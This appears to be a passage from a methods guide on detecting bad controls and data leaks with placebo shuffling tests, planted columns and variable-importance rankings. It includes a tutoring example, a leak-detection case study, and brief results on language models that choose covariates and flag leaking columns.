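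Automatically removing suspected variables can also do harm. In one test by Upendra and colleagues, planted leaks in linked tables did not reduce the macro-F1 score (0.674 without them, 0.688 with them), but the detection rule then removed many legitimate columns and the score fell to 0.561. In a run in their companion paper, the rule removed all three planted leaks but also ten original columns, so the remaining loss of accuracy could not be attributed to the leaks.

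For a causal model, the analyst removes the variable from the nuisance models and the heterogeneity model, then estimates the effect again. A shift larger than the usual difference between two runs shows that the variable influences the estimate, but not which estimate is right, as in the example of the two schools with identical data.

An estimate that stays the same is more helpful than one that changes. If removing the variable and its near-copies changes neither the average effect nor the effects for important groups, keeping or dropping the variable makes no practical difference.

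### 7. Rank the variables in each nuisance model

A bad control can bias every estimate without appearing in the heterogeneity ranking, so the analyst should also rank the variables in the models for the treatment and the outcome, and first check those that rank high in both. In the chess-club example with ten extra predictors of marks, comparing the two lists would have reduced the number of suspected variables from eleven to one.

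Family income would also have stayed on the list, and the study needs to control for it. The analyst therefore has to return to the causal graph and argue for keeping or dropping each variable that appears on both lists.

The treatment ranking can also explain why some people have nobody to be compared with. In the published Australian study, many people had such a low predicted chance of holding a degree that there were no similar graduates. The variables ranked highest in the treatment model are the likely reason.

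### Placebo tests and their blind spot

A placebo test runs the whole analysis on data where the treatment cannot have an effect. The analyst shuffles the treatment column, so each person gets someone else's value, and checks that the estimated effect is close to zero. A second version shuffles the outcome instead.

Rehill and Biddle ran both tests. In the preprint, the estimated effect of a year of education was $5,753 with the real data, $9 with shuffled education and −$716 with shuffled income. The standard errors of the last two were $256 and $535, so neither differs clearly from zero. The published study of bachelor's degrees also found no statistically significant average effect in either test. But with shuffled income, the individual estimates still varied with whether the person really had a degree. Rehill and Biddle thought this might point to a problem with how the study removes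 selection, and suggested looking for more data for the nuisance models or a different design.

Passing a shuffling test does not clear a suspected bad control. For example, the teacher's rating is a collider, and controlling for it reduces the estimated effect of tutoring from 1 to 0. Shuffling tutoring removes its connection with marks and ratings, so its coefficient is zero. Shuffling the marks also gives a coefficient of zero. The analysis therefore passes both tests, even though it misses the whole effect in the real data.

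Shuffling cannot detect an omitted confounder either, because it also breaks the link between the confounder and the shuffled column. The table shows the result each test would give in the tutoring examples, ignoring sampling error. The true effect is 1 in every row.

| Choice of controls | Estimated effect | Treatment shuffled | Outcome shuffled | Last year's mark as the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
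| Family income included | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Family income omitted | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Chess club included | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Teacher's rating included | 0.0 | 0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Knowledge of this year's syllabus included | 0.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Shuffling tests the models and the code. If the estimates consistently differ from zero over many shuffles, the models may be overfitting or the code may contain an error. A single significant result means little, since about 5 in 100 shuffles should reach the 5 per cent level by chance.

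The last column shows a more demanding placebo test, which replaces the outcome with one the treatment could not have affected. Tutoring this year cannot change last year's mark, so any estimate other than zero is a warning. The figures assume that the other causes of this year's marks had the same effect on last year's, except for knowledge of the syllabus, which nobody had studied yet. They also assume that last year's marks did not influence who got a tutor.

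Under these assumptions, the test can distinguish the two schools. At the first, tutoring's estimated effect on last year's mark is 0 without controlling for chess and −0.2 when controlling for it. At the second, where chess improves marks, the estimate is 0.2 without the control and 0 with it. The test can distinguish the schools when the original variables could not because it adds last year's marks and the knowledge that tutoring cannot affect the past.

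It still misses the mediator in the last row, even though including that mediator removes the whole effect, so a clean result does not replace the causal graph.

Shuffling has a different weakness in predictive models, where it can show that a model predicts the outcome but not whether it does so legitimately. Korkmaz shuffled the outcomes while keeping the model's predictions fixed, then checked whether the predictions matched the real outcomes better than the shuffled ones. In simulated data with no genuine signal, the test always detected a planted column that was a noisy copy of the outcome. But when the data contained a genuine signal, the test often flagged clean models too.

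### Testing the ranking itself

An analyst who finds nothing suspicious in a ranking needs to know whether the ranking would have revealed a fault. They can test this by adding to the same dataset variables that are already known to be valid or faulty.

**A random column.** The importance of a column of random numbers shows how high a useless variable can score. Split counts favour variables with many cut points, so the random column should have as many as the suspected variable. A shuffled copy of that variable does, because it contains the same values. If the analyst adds 19 shuffled copies, a variable that is irrelevant and unrelated to the other columns has a 1 in 20 chance of outranking all the copies. With 33 variables to check, one or two irrelevant ones could still outrank their copies by chance.

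**A damaged copy of an expected variable.** The analyst can also replace a variable that ought to matter with a partly shuffled copy, then refit the model. Repeating this with 10, 25, 50 and 100 per cent of the values shuffled shows how bad an error must be before the variable leaves the top of the list. In the published Australian ranking, date of birth scores 0.234 and the tenth variable scores 0.029. By the rough formula for faulty merges, at least 88 per cent of the birth dates would have to be wrong before the variable dropped out of the top ten, so its presence there is very weak evidence that the dates are right.

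Deliberately adding a column made from the outcome plus noise tests whether the ranking can expose a leak. Korkmaz added each patient's average outcome to a simulated dataset, and the model's AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.92 even though the split between training and test patients stayed the same.

The ranking and the rule for acting on it need separate tests. When Upendra and colleagues planted three leaks in the main table, the chance that a leak outranked an ordinary column was above 90 per cent on all five tasks. But in one of the three databases, the rule flagged none of the leaks because no column reached the cut-off for removal.

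In a causal study, the analyst can plant a bad control by adding together the treatment, the outcome and some noise to make a collider. The table shows this test on the tutoring example, with ten extra predictors of marks and a true effect that is again 1. More noise makes the collider weaker.

| Variance of the added noise | Estimated effect of tutoring | Score of the planted collider | Score of each extra predictor | Rank of the collider, out of 12 |
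|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.06 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 11 |
| 9 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.90 | 12 |

This ranking would expose a collider that halves the estimated effect, but not one that reduces it by a third, so a reassuring ranking does not prove that the controls are sound. The analyst must remove the planted column before the final analysis.

### Why the controls have to match

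A poorly chosen control can make an attribution look better than it is. In *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) studied a model that predicts how altering a gene affects a cell. They simulated data for 128 genes, so they knew which genes directly regulated which others, and tested whether attributions could recover those links.

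One test simulated an analyst who had checked only the six genes that respond most strongly to each alteration. The attributions recovered the known links much better than two random controls, one with random target genes and one with shuffled alterations. On that evidence, the method seemed to have discovered how the genes regulate one another.

The researchers then compared the real network with randomly rewired versions in which every gene kept its number of incoming and outgoing links. The attributions matched the real network no better than the rewired ones. The attributions picked out genes that respond strongly but did not distinguish the direct targets of the altered gene. When all the links were known, one kind of attribution matched the real network modestly better than the rewired ones.

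The same problem affects a shuffled copy of a table column. Shuffling preserves the column's values but breaks its correlation with the other columns. An irrelevant variable correlated with an important one can therefore outrank all its shuffled copies, as a near-copy of an important variable did in Bénard and Josse's simulation. A better control for the mother's occupation would be a copy shuffled only among people whose fathers had similar jobs, which preserves most of the correlation with the father's occupation.

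### Automatic flagging

Software can run the AUC and duplicate checks on every column. Language models might help work out what a column means, which is hard to do with fixed rules.

*SurroPilot* (2026) reports tests of language models on a platform for analysing clinical trials. The models chose mediators and covariates (background variables), and the researchers compared these choices with experts' lists. GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-nano matched the experts' mediators perfectly and recovered 88 and 91 per cent of their covariates. Open models such as Llama-3 were less accurate. Recognizing mediators is part of finding bad controls, but agreement with experts does not prove that the experts were right.

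Colliders may be harder. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025), a benchmark of statistical traps, describes language models as "particularly prone" to the false associations that colliders create. It predates the current models, which may do better.

A language model could also write down an expected ranking before anyone fits the predictive model. A good ranking requires accurate information about how strongly variables are related in the real world. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) tests language models on this against large population surveys and calls for improvements in their statistical accuracy. *Linear-LLM-SCM* (2026) benchmarks their ability to supply the coefficients of linear causal models.

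These studies measure related skills, not how often a language model correctly flags a leaking column or predicts an importance ranking. Liu and Yang's test of GPT-6 Astra comes closer, but it used faults planted in models, not in data.

An analyst can measure how accurately a language model flags leaks by adding known leaks to the list of variables. Suppose the list has 190 ordinary variables and 10 planted leaks, and the model flags 9 of the leaks and 19 of the ordinary variables. It has found 90 per cent of the leaks, but only 9 of its 28 flags, or 32 per cent, are correct. That is good enough for choosing which variables to investigate, but much too low for deleting them automatically.

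### A case taken from suspicion to verdict

Padi and colleagues used these steps together on the 2009 data. Recent accuracy ranked first and had a suspiciously high AUC on its own, and they traced both results to the repeated rows in the raw file.

Other researchers had already documented the repeats and reported that removing them lowered a well-known model's AUC from about 0.86 to between 0.73 and 0.75.

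The removal test had also shown signs of a problem. On the faulty data, the AUC rose from 0.805 with the top-ranked feature removed to 0.817 with the top two removed, but removing useful information should not improve predictions. On the rebuilt data, the AUC falls with every further removal tested.

The researchers removed the repeated rows and kept recent accuracy as a feature. Deleting it would have removed a legitimate predictor, and the repeated rows would still have leaked answers into the other measures of past accuracy.
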